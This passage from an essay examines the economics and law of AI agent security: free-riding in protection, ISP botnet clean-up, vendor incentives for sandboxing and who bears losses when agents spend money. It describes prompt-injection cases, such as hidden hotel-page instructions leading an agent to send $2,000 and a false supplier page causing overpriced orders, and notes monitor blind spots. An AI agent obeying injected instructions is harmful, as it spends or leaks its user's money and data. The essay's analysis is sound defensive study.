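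Two travellers who each have both of their passport scans in their mailboxes face a similar problem, because a thief who gets into either mailbox gets both scans. One traveller may pay to protect her own agent and still lose her data if the other's agent is unprotected.

In the model, a party without protection has a probability *p* of causing its own loss *L*. An unprotected partner passes on the same loss with probability *q*. Protection costs *c* and removes the first risk but not the second, and the loss can happen only once. Kunreuther and Heal use *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = $1,000 and *c* = $95, which gives each party these expected costs:

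| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| You buy protection | $95 | $295 |
| You don't | $100 | $280 |

Protection that costs $95 is worth *pL*, or $100, if your partner is also protected, so buying it saves you $5. If your partner is unprotected, it is worth only *pL*(1 − *q*), or $80, because in a fifth of cases the loss would have reached you anyway, so buying it leaves you $15 worse off. Whenever the cost lies between those two values, two outcomes are stable: both parties buy protection or neither does. Each party's expected cost is $95 if both buy and $280 if neither does, but when neither has protection, neither can lower its cost by buying it alone.

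The problem gets worse in a network where one unprotected member can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protection is worth $100 × 0.8ᵏ to someone with *k* unprotected contacts, or about $33 with five and $11 with ten. The value approaches zero as *k* grows, so even very cheap protection stops being worthwhile for someone who expects nobody else to buy it.

The same arithmetic can also encourage people to buy protection. If it costs $50, it is worth buying for anyone with no more than three unprotected contacts. Once enough people in a group have it, the rest have a reason to buy it too, an effect Kunreuther and Heal call tipping.

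How well the model fits agents depends on the harm. It fits a leaked passport scan, because the traveller's own protection can't secure the copy in her friend's mailbox. It fits a fraudulent message from a friend's hijacked agent less well, because if the traveller's agent has no power to transfer money, no message can make it do so. This limit on her agent keeps most of its value even when her friends are careless.

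Protection can also affect strangers by redirecting attackers. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to the neighbours, while hidden protection makes burglary riskier everywhere. They cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a concealed transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. The study estimated that owners who installed it received less than 10% of its total benefit, and the rest went to other people. This estimate comes from real crime data, unlike the airline figures. No one has made a comparable estimate for agents.

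### Home computers in botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. An infected computer often keeps working normally for its owner while it sends spam or attacks websites, so most of the harm falls on others. Similarly, if an agent emailed strangers while it kept comparing hotel rooms for its owner, the owner would find the emails hard to notice.

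In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) measured where the infected machines were. They used a domain that nobody had ever used for real mail, so practically everything arriving there was spam. Between 2005 and 2008, about 138 million different internet addresses connected to it. Ten internet providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses, and 50 providers for more than half. Counting addresses doesn't give an exact count of machines, since one machine can use several addresses and several machines can share one, but the pattern held when the researchers checked it against the volume of spam.

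Dealing with 50 providers is far more practical than persuading millions of owners. The providers also had some choice about how much to do. Those of similar size typically differed by a factor of 100 in their number of infected machines, and often by more than a factor of ten even within one country.

Most providers seem to have used little of this power. One with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. Even a 1% infection rate, which is below the usual estimates, would have meant 40,000 infected machines.

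The costs come from interviews with 57 people in the industry, conducted in 2007 for *Economics of Malware* (Van Eeten and Bauer, 2008). One provider said phoning a customer cost it €16, and others gave similar figures. At that price, calling each of 40,000 infected customers once would cost €640,000, or about 16 cents per customer when spread across all four million customers. Another provider automatically moved infected customers to a restricted connection where they could reach little except repair tools. A security officer there said this cost "a server or two" plus staff time.

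These figures suggest that providers could limit the harm more cheaply than owners could. But neither study measured what a clean-up cost owners, and a customer who gets a call still has to repair the machine. The provider's clearest advantage is that it can learn about an infection from complaints and disconnect the machine, while the owner may not know anything is wrong. Clayton, who studies the economics of malware, modelled a scheme in which the government also paid for the repairs, and estimated that it could cost taxpayers less than a dollar per person per year.

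*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 220 customers of a European internet provider. The customers' cameras, routers or other devices had caught Mirai, malware that spread through factory-set passwords. When the provider restricted customers' connections and told them why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone made no measurable difference compared with doing nothing.

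The benefit of the restricted connection is smaller than the 92% figure suggests, because 58–74% of infections disappeared even when nobody notified the customers. Mirai doesn't permanently install itself, so restarting a device can remove it. Still, the provider cleared up many infections that would otherwise have lasted longer, even though many customers misunderstood the problem and, for example, ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a camera. Customers of the provider's cheaper brand got emails at most.

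Providers did more to prevent harm when it also affected them. In one case, spammers opened more than a thousand email accounts with a provider, and other companies refused its mail. The provider received 30,000 calls from customers whose messages weren't arriving. At €8 per incoming call, the figure given in the interviews, those calls would have cost €240,000. The provider then spent millions on monitoring equipment and blocked a common route for spam, which its business managers had resisted for years. Amazon's refusal to serve Muse could put similar pressure on Meta, since an agent that can't shop at Amazon is worth less to its users.

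When one provider offered an email virus filter as a paid extra, no more than 10% of customers bought it. The company then included the filter in every subscription because it expected to save money overall. Someone at the company told Van Eeten and Bauer that customers don't pay for such a service when paying is optional.

OpenAI and Meta have more control than these internet providers had, because they run the computers their agents work on. They can inspect an agent's actions, pause it and repair it without asking the customer to do anything. Nobody has that control over the thousands of OpenClaw installations that owners have left open to the internet.

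### Do agents make the problem bigger?

Two works from 2026 argue that they do. Both rest on models and reasoning, and neither measures any harm.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having a machine do a task, which keeps falling as computing improves, with the cost of checking the result, which falls much more slowly because it takes human time. The amount of work machines can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check. A company that uses unchecked work keeps the savings, while some of the risk falls on everyone else, so using it can be profitable even when it is bad for society. The paper calls the resulting hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality.

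The argument is mainly about companies, but it applies to households too. The traveller can check the date on a ticket in seconds. To find out whether her agent revealed too much about her friend to hotels, she would have to read all twelve messages it sent them, and the friend would suffer most of the harm if the traveller didn't check.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. Anthropic's test with coding agents was more encouraging, since the automatic reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about subtle mistakes that two similar models might both miss.

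*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an "externality of action". In its invented example, a purchasing agent reads false information on a supplier's web page, ignores a cheaper rival, and places 40 overpriced orders before anyone reviews them. The company overpays, and the rival loses sales although it had no part in the decision to use an agent. A clerk who misread the page might place one bad order, but the agent repeats the mistake until someone stops it.

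Their model of how much to supervise an agent shows what happens when some of the harm falls on others. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the basic harm from an unreviewed one. A factor *β* makes the harm grow as unreviewed mistakes build on one another. The average cost per action is

*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

and, when *h* is somewhat less than *r*, it is lowest at *a* = (*r* − *h*) ÷ 2*βh*.

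Suppose a review costs 10 cents, *β* is 1.5 as in Darapaneni and colleagues' illustration, and an unreviewed action does 8 cents of harm, of which the user bears only 3. She minimizes her own costs by leaving 78% of actions unreviewed, but the share that minimizes the total cost, including harm to others, is 8%. Her choice raises that total from 9.9 cents per action to 15.7. The division of the harm is invented, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the quantities in their formula for any real agent.

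They also argue that harm done by an agent is unusually hard to trace. In their example, the loss resulted from the supplier's false page, the model's reliance on it, the company's decision to let the agent place orders, and the delay before anyone reviewed those orders. Without a record of what the agent read and did, the rival can't show who caused its lost sales. When the post about Shambaugh appeared, he didn't even know who was running the agent that wrote it.

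## When does it pay a vendor to build containment in?

Building containment in pays a vendor when it protects the vendor's own computers, wins customers who can verify the containment, or lets the agent do more work without supervision. When the benefit goes mainly to strangers, or to users who can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, spending more on containment may only raise the vendor's costs. Vendors' behavior is consistent with both claims. OpenAI and Meta include an isolated computer even in their cheapest plans, but vendors have also released agents with weaknesses they knew about.

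### Reasons to spend too little

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. CyBOK's *Security Economics* credits him with starting the field. He traced many weaknesses to the race to be first to market. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch. Such markets often end up with one dominant company, so releasing a product early can be worth more than making it secure. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational.

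Agents have some of the same features. Once an agent has adapted to a household's habits and is connected to its mail, calendar and shops, replacing it is a nuisance. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before the launch, and ran dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead.

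Vendors also need other companies to build software for their platforms. Anderson thought this explained why early versions of Windows had so little security, since strict controls would have made programmers' work harder. A vendor that wants thousands of apps to connect to its agent has a similar reason to keep its security requirements light.

Even a patient vendor has trouble charging for safety that buyers can't see. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 with used cars. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons sell.

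Someone choosing between two agents is in much the same position, and even experts can struggle. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI had hardly explained in its announcement how it dealt with prompt injection, his biggest question about the product. OpenAI's security chief posted a fuller account only after the launch.

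Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects to the lemons story on the grounds that sellers don't know how good their security is either. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. The objection has some merit for agents, since Anthropic learned from an outsider that Cowork's network filter let files out. If vendors don't know how safe their agents are, making them disclose what they know won't help buyers much, so someone has to test the agents.

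Who pays for the tests matters too. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the security products it was going to rely on. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, has the vendor hire the evaluator. Anderson found that vendors shopped around for the most lenient evaluator, and he was not satisfied with any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

He also pointed out that a computer owner might spend $100 to protect herself but not $1 to stop criminals from using her machine to attack Amazon. Vendors have the same weak motive to prevent harm to strangers.

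### Reasons to spend anyway

Claude runs code in claude.ai on Anthropic's own servers, so code that escaped containment would threaten the company and all its other customers. Anthropic says its work before launch was mostly about protecting its infrastructure and keeping customers separate from one another. Self-interest was reason enough to do this, but it doesn't fully explain Anthropic's containment work, because the company also built a virtual machine for Cowork, which runs on the user's computer.

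Vendors build containment in partly because it makes an agent more useful, which benefits them directly through products they can sell and work their own staff can hand over. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that programmers can leave the agent to work unattended. It also says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to allow a year earlier. A vendor that can't limit the possible damage may have to keep a product off the market, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

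Concern for its reputation gives a vendor a reason to build containment in when customers can see what went wrong, as they could with Microsoft's Recall. Business customers can find problems that households would miss, because they employ people to check a product's security before they buy it.

Legal responsibility can also change behaviour, and Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A vendor's security budget is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people.

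### How much is worth spending?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Let *L* be the potential loss, which is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the firm's net gain is

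[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Each dollar achieves a little less than the one before. The firm should stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−*S*′(*z*, *v*) × *L* = 1

where *S*′ is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending.

A numerical answer requires a formula for *S*. One of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β

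where α and β describe how productive the spending is. With their values of α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. Take a firm with a potential loss of $400,000 and a 50% chance that an attack succeeds, so its expected loss is $200,000. Its best spending is $41,421, about 21% of the expected loss. That lowers the chance of success to 35% and leaves the firm $17,157 better off. If it spent $100,000 instead, it would save $100,000 in expected losses and gain nothing overall.

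In this family, the best amount to spend is never more than (β ÷ (β + 1))^(β+1) of the expected loss. That limit is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb proved that the 37% ceiling also applies to their second family, in which very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and potential loss, a firm in that family should spend nothing unless *v* is between about 10% and 70%. An agent that reads whatever strangers send it may be above that range if the vendor's only defence is to train the model to recognise every trick. The vendor might do better to limit what a deceived agent can reach.

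The 37% figure is a maximum that depends on several assumptions: the firm cares only about average losses, faces a single threat, can't suffer a catastrophe, and has no new fixed costs. The last assumption fits containment poorly, because a vendor has to design and test a virtual machine before it protects anyone. In the example, if getting started cost more than $17,157, the firm would do best to spend nothing. A vendor with millions of users can cover such a cost more easily. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have extended the 37% maximum to many other formulas, but that Willemson and Hausken found cases where it doesn't hold.

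The most important assumption here is that only the firm's own loss counts. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that adds the losses of other organisations and individuals. The table applies that idea to an attack with a total potential loss of $800,000, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of the loss the vendor bears | Vendor's best spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Spending plus everyone's expected losses |
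|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 25% | $300,000 |
| Three-quarters | $73,205 | 29% | $304,145 |
| Half | $41,421 | 35% | $324,264 |
| A quarter | $0 | 50% | $400,000 |

With these numbers, a vendor that bears a quarter of the loss has no reason to spend anything on containment, but one that bears three-quarters produces nearly as good a result as one that bears all of it.

### When one company supplies the model and others sell the product

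Gordon and Loeb's firm makes its decision alone. Many companies that sell AI products rent the model from someone else, and then each may hope the other will pay for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

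1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Safety training lowers the cost of accidents, which the firms bear through lost reputation or fines. A firm's cost per sale is

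*a* + *b* ÷ *N*^β

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *b* is the part of the cost that training can reduce, and *a* is the rest. This has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first family. *N* is the firm's own training data plus the provider's data raised to a power below one, because general data is less useful for a particular firm's task. If that power is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth about 100 of the firm's.

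Each firm has a target for *N* and adds only enough examples to cover any shortfall left by the provider. A firm with a target of 150 would add 50 examples of its own. If the provider supplied 40,000 examples, which count as 200 toward *N*, the firm would add none.

Competition tends to raise this target above the level that maximises the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. With five firms, very similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give a target nearly twice the one that maximises industry profit. Industry profit leaves out accident losses that fall on consumers, so the higher target doesn't mean the products are too safe.

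The provider, by contrast, invests too little in training, because it has already paid for the training when it bargains over fees and gets only part of what the training is worth to the firms. Suppose it charges by subscription, bargaining gives it half of each firm's gain, and the power in the formula is again 0.5. As long as the firms are still adding their own training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The products are no less safe, because the firms make up the difference, but each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the provider's training already exceeds the firms' target, nobody makes up a shortfall.

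Minimum standards never reduce safety in Tsoy's model. A standard for the finished product raises safety if it exceeds the firms' own target and otherwise has no effect. A standard for the provider makes it do more safety training, but the finished product becomes safer only if that training exceeds the firms' target. A moderate standard for the provider can raise industry profit because the firms no longer have to duplicate the provider's work. A very strict standard can cut profits so far that firms stop using the provider's model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

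### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their simplest model has one provider and one specialist firm that adapts the provider's technology. The two agree how to share the revenue, then the provider brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise further. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, while each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds. The table applies their formulas, assuming that the two companies share revenue equally and every other constant is 1.

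| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.38 lowers the product's safety, which would have reached 0.50 without the rule. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.38 regardless, so it contributes nothing and still collects half the revenue. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will lower safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

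Rules that bind both companies can leave both better off. Each would gain if the other contributed more, but the specialist can promise to contribute and then cut back once the provider has spent its money. A law makes that promise binding, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the different results to the quadratic costs in the earlier model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two of the assumptions seem especially important. First, Laufer and colleagues' model fixes the revenue shares before the provider invests, so the provider can save money on safety without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model the companies bargain afterwards, and a provider that has done less can't charge as much. Second, Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total level of safety and fill whatever gap the provider leaves, so a weak rule requires nothing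 they weren't already doing. Without a rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so any cut by the provider lowers the final level of safety. A weak rule makes the specialist cover part of that cut, which is why the provider can afford to make it. A regulator would therefore want to know how the companies' contracts work before setting a rule for only one of them.

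Both models are about improving an AI's behaviour, mainly through training, and neither covers isolation. Their broad lesson about shared work still applies. If a model provider also supplied a well-tested sandbox, every vendor that rented its model could use it, but the provider might build too little because it couldn't charge for the full benefit. The formulas apply less well, because Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful, whereas isolation often leaves tasks unfinished. Training also improves a model gradually, while a virtual machine protects nobody until the vendor has finished building it, and a little more training can't make up for a missing boundary.

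Both models apply best to smaller vendors, because the makers of dots, Muse and Cowork use their own AI models and have no partner to leave the work to.

### What vendors have done

Anderson's account of pricing gives a reason to expect vendors to sell safety as an extra. Companies often make their cheap version worse on purpose, so that customers who can afford more will pay for the better one. He quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten richer passengers into buying second-class tickets.

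OpenAI and Meta don't reserve isolation for their more expensive plans. It comes with free Muse and with the $20 ChatGPT plan, on which OpenAI was already testing dots in November, according to Dent's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). Removing isolation would save a vendor some money but put its own servers at risk. Weaker checks could save computing without endangering the vendor, and outsiders can't tell whether customers on cheaper plans get them.

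Business customers get more control. Any Cowork user can share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them. In a business, an administrator can also decide which folders employees may share and which local connectors they may install. Companies' security teams, which households don't have, asked why they couldn't monitor Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic advises other developers to expect the same question. Olson (2026), in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, thought that making such agents secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market realised.

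Vendors have restricted the parts of an agent that users miss least. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), an earlier agent had only limited network access when it ran code but could still use a web browser and connect to services such as Google Drive. Cutting off the browser's network access would have removed much of the reason to use the product. In a later account of Atlas, a browser that people were already using, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "remains an open challenge".

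Anthropic's repairs also look like Anderson's "version 3". The company fixed the flaws in Claude Code's startup and in Cowork's network filter only after outsiders found them in released products. For Cowork, it had to put the new filter inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on haste. While preparing claude.ai, Anthropic focused its security review on the parts it had written itself because it expected them to be the weakest. Across its products, the established isolation software held up, and the network filter that failed was one of Anthropic's own. Anthropic might not have found the flaw even if it had spent more before launch. It has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so experts, at least, can inspect it. But Anthropic chose which failures to write about,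 so its account doesn't show how many reports led to no change.

### Who pays when the agent is free?

OpenClaw has no seller that earns more when the agent is safer or loses customers when it fails. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the project itself has almost nothing to lose, so it would spend almost nothing on protection, however much its users could lose. A user might be willing to pay $5 towards better isolation, but she would get it whether or not she paid.

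Protection is available, but owners have to arrange it. In a 2026 checklist, the login software company Auth0 tells them to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox mode, which takes a couple of lines in the settings. The password manager company 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer then moved the free software to a second computer, a dedicated Mac mini, and gave it its own email address and 1Password account.

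Owners who don't take such steps may not find out about the harm that results. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the researcher O'Reilly, who warned that an intruder on an exposed OpenClaw server could read months of private messages and change what the agent showed its owner. An owner who sees only what the intruder allows has no reason to spend more on protection.

Tsoy finds a similar gap for models that anyone can download. Firms that use them generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider collects fees from many customers and improves the model for all of them. The result doesn't apply directly to OpenClaw, which is software that runs a model, but OpenClaw also lacks a company with a paying customer base to protect.

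A sponsor could fill part of the gap. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) reported in February that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI, and that the project would probably move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. Recent releases had already made OpenClaw's default configuration safer. OpenAI has some reason to help, since it can earn fees when OpenClaw owners use its models. But it also sells dots, and a free agent that is safe and easy to run would compete with them.

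Some improvements would cost little. The sandbox mode already exists, so the project could turn it on for everyone. The main expense would be answering complaints from owners whose tasks stopped working, and a project without customers has no revenue to pay anyone to do that.

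## Who bears the loss today when an agent spends or loses money?

In the United States, a user usually bears the loss when her agent buys the wrong thing or spends more than she allowed. If a thief steals her bank login from the agent, the bank bears most of the loss under federal law, as long as she reports the theft in time. The law is unclear about who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it send her money to someone else. In autumn 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents did, and by December regulators were looking into those terms.

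### Four ways to lose money on a trip

Suppose the traveller has asked her agent to book a flight to the wedding in Lisbon in May and to spend no more than $400. She has also given it the login to her bank account. She could lose money in four ways:

- The agent misreads the date and buys a $380 non-refundable ticket for March.
- It gets the date right but pays $650.
- Hidden instructions on a hotel's web page lead it to send $2,000 from her account to a stranger.
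- A thief breaks into the computer where the vendor keeps her login and uses it to send himself $2,000.

The bank's records look much the same in all four cases, with a correct login followed by a valid instruction. Who bears the loss depends on who made the payment and what permission they had, which the records may not show.

### When a transfer counts as unauthorized

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover debit card payments, transfers through apps such as Zelle, and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. They limit what a customer can lose through an "unauthorized" transfer. A transfer is unauthorized only if it meets all of these conditions:

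1. A person other than the customer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so, meaning no permission that the customer had really given.
3. The customer got no benefit from it.
4. The customer hadn't given that person a card, code or other means of access to the account. If she had, she must already have told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorized.

The fourth condition matters most for agents. The official commentary on Regulation E applies it when a customer gives a family member or co-worker her card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission. The customer is fully liable for what that person spends until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The condition doesn't apply to someone who got the card or code by fraud or robbery.

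If a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it:

| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or login | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | As above, plus everything the thief takes between the 60th day and her report |

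The bank can charge her the larger amounts only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the losses. Suppose the traveller learns on Monday that a thief has her login and has already taken $300. If she calls the bank by Wednesday, she loses $50. If she waits until the following Monday and the thief takes another $1,700 on Friday, she loses $500 and the bank loses $1,500. If she never opens her statements, she could eventually lose everything in the account.

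Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. A customer who writes her PIN on her debit card is still liable only for the amounts in the table. Choosing a badly protected agent shouldn't raise the limits either, as long as the transfer counts as unauthorized.

Once a customer reports an error, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it puts the money back in her account while it investigates. If the dispute goes to court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

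### Who made the transfer, the customer or the software?

Congress passed the act decades before anyone could give a language model their bank login. Depending on how it is applied, the customer is liable for whatever her agent does or the bank bears at least some of that liability.

There are two arguments for holding the customer liable. The first is that the agent is her tool, so she started the transfer herself and it fails the first condition. State contract law gives this some support. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if nobody reviews the deal, and under its official comments, people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. The second argument is that the vendor is the person to whom she gave her login. In Regulation E, "person" includes a company, so the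 vendor would be like the co-worker with the card, and she would pay until she told the bank to stop.

The argument for holding the bank liable is that the traveller permitted only the purchase of one ticket for May, costing up to $400. She gave nobody authority to send $2,000 to a stranger. An AI agent is neither a human being nor an organization, so the exception for a "person" who has been given the means of access doesn't cover it.

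This argument has a problem, because the word "person" also appears in the first condition, which requires that a person other than the customer started the transfer. If the agent isn't a person, the traveller has to identify someone else who is. She can name the attacker if the agent was hijacked, but if it misread a date, she can name only the vendor, which makes the exception relevant again. So the case against the bank is much weaker for an agent's own mistakes than for attacks.

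Even when an attacker hijacks an agent, it is hard to classify the payment as authorized or unauthorized. If a fraudster tricks someone into revealing her password and then empties her account, the transfer is unauthorized, according to 2021 guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If he tricks her into sending the money herself, it generally isn't, because she started the transfer. A hijacking doesn't clearly fit either case, because the attacker never learns the traveller's password and she never decides to pay him.

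The traveller would compare the attacker to a criminal who takes remote control of her laptop while she is logged in to her bank and clicks "send". She would argue that the bank should refund her because she didn't start the transfer and the criminal had no authority to make it. The bank would compare the agent to an assistant who has her login and falls for a fake invoice. It would argue that she should bear the loss because the assistant made a bad decision with access she had given him. The traveller's comparison seems closer when the agent follows the attacker's instructions word for word, and the bank's seems closer when a false price or review misleads the agent. No American court seems to have decided the question. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers think agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection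 law and lead to lawsuits.

The simplest case for the traveller is when a thief steals her login from the vendor. She gave the login to the vendor, not to the thief, and nobody authorised him to use it, so her loss should stay within the limits in the table.

Evidence may matter as much as the law. The bank can show a correct login and a valid payment instruction. The hotel page with the hidden instructions may have changed by the time anyone looks, so the best record of what the agent read is probably on the vendor's servers. Although the bank has the burden of proof, a customer who can't explain what happened may find it hard to take a dispute beyond the first phone call.

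Approval prompts also affect who pays. A traveller who approves the March ticket without noticing the mistake has still plainly authorized it, and her approval becomes the bank's best evidence against her. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so many users may be accepting liability for mistakes they didn't notice.

### Credit cards

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, however long she takes to notice. The major card networks also promise, with some exceptions, that customers won't pay anything for unauthorized purchases. When a card company refunds a fraudulent online purchase, it often recovers the money from the merchant, so an airline or hotel may bear the loss.

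However, authority is defined more broadly than it is for bank transfers. A purchase counts as authorized if the buyer had apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder's own actions made it reasonable for the shop to think the buyer had permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had given a fuel card to the chief pilot of a jet it leased and told him not to use the card for charter flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for them anyway. A federal appeals court held that the company had to pay, because the fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the restriction. Similarly, an airline that sells a $650 ticket to the traveller's agent has no way of knowing about her $400 limit.

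A credit card also lets her dispute a charge if the seller didn't deliver what was agreed, and withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. That wouldn't help with the March ticket, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Her best chance there is to notice quickly. When someone books directly with an airline at least a week before a flight to or from the United States, the airline must either let them cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment.

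These are the likely results if the traveller reports the problem promptly and the seller doesn't offer a refund:

| What the agent or thief does | Bank transfer or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys a ticket for March | Traveller pays | Traveller pays |
| Agent pays $650 instead of $400 | Traveller pays | Traveller probably pays |
| Attacker hijacks the agent and takes $2,000 | Unsettled: she loses either $50 or $2,000 | Unsettled: she loses either $50 at most or $2,000 |
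| Thief uses a login or card number stolen from the vendor | Bank pays all but $50 | Card company or shop pays all but $50 at most |

If the traveller only tells the agent to spend no more than $400, she pays when it loses track of that limit. A card that declines anything above $400 would stop the $650 purchase.

### Europe and Britain

Under European Union law, a bank generally has to refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the customer didn't consent to it in the way she had agreed with the bank. She can still lose up to €50 if someone uses a lost or stolen card or login, or up to £35 under the similar British rules. Customers often have to confirm online payments on their phones. A traveller who confirmed the March ticket this way would have consented to the payment, so she would pay for it in Europe too.

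A customer's carelessness affects her liability more in Europe and Britain than in America. A customer there can lose the full amount if she was grossly negligent in protecting her login. A bank could argue that giving the login to an agent was grossly negligent, but the argument's success probably depends on what the bank had told her and how the agent stored the login.

The European rules also let a licensed payment initiation service start payments from a customer's account with her consent. If such a payment is unauthorized, the bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. The traveller would have a clearer route to a refund after a hijacking if her agent paid through such a service than if it logged in with her password. Paying this way wouldn't help her if the agent booked the wrong date. Most European countries give online shoppers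 14 days to return goods for any reason, but that right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates.

### What American banks did in autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse in early September, and by September 24 a coalition of global banks was warning that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

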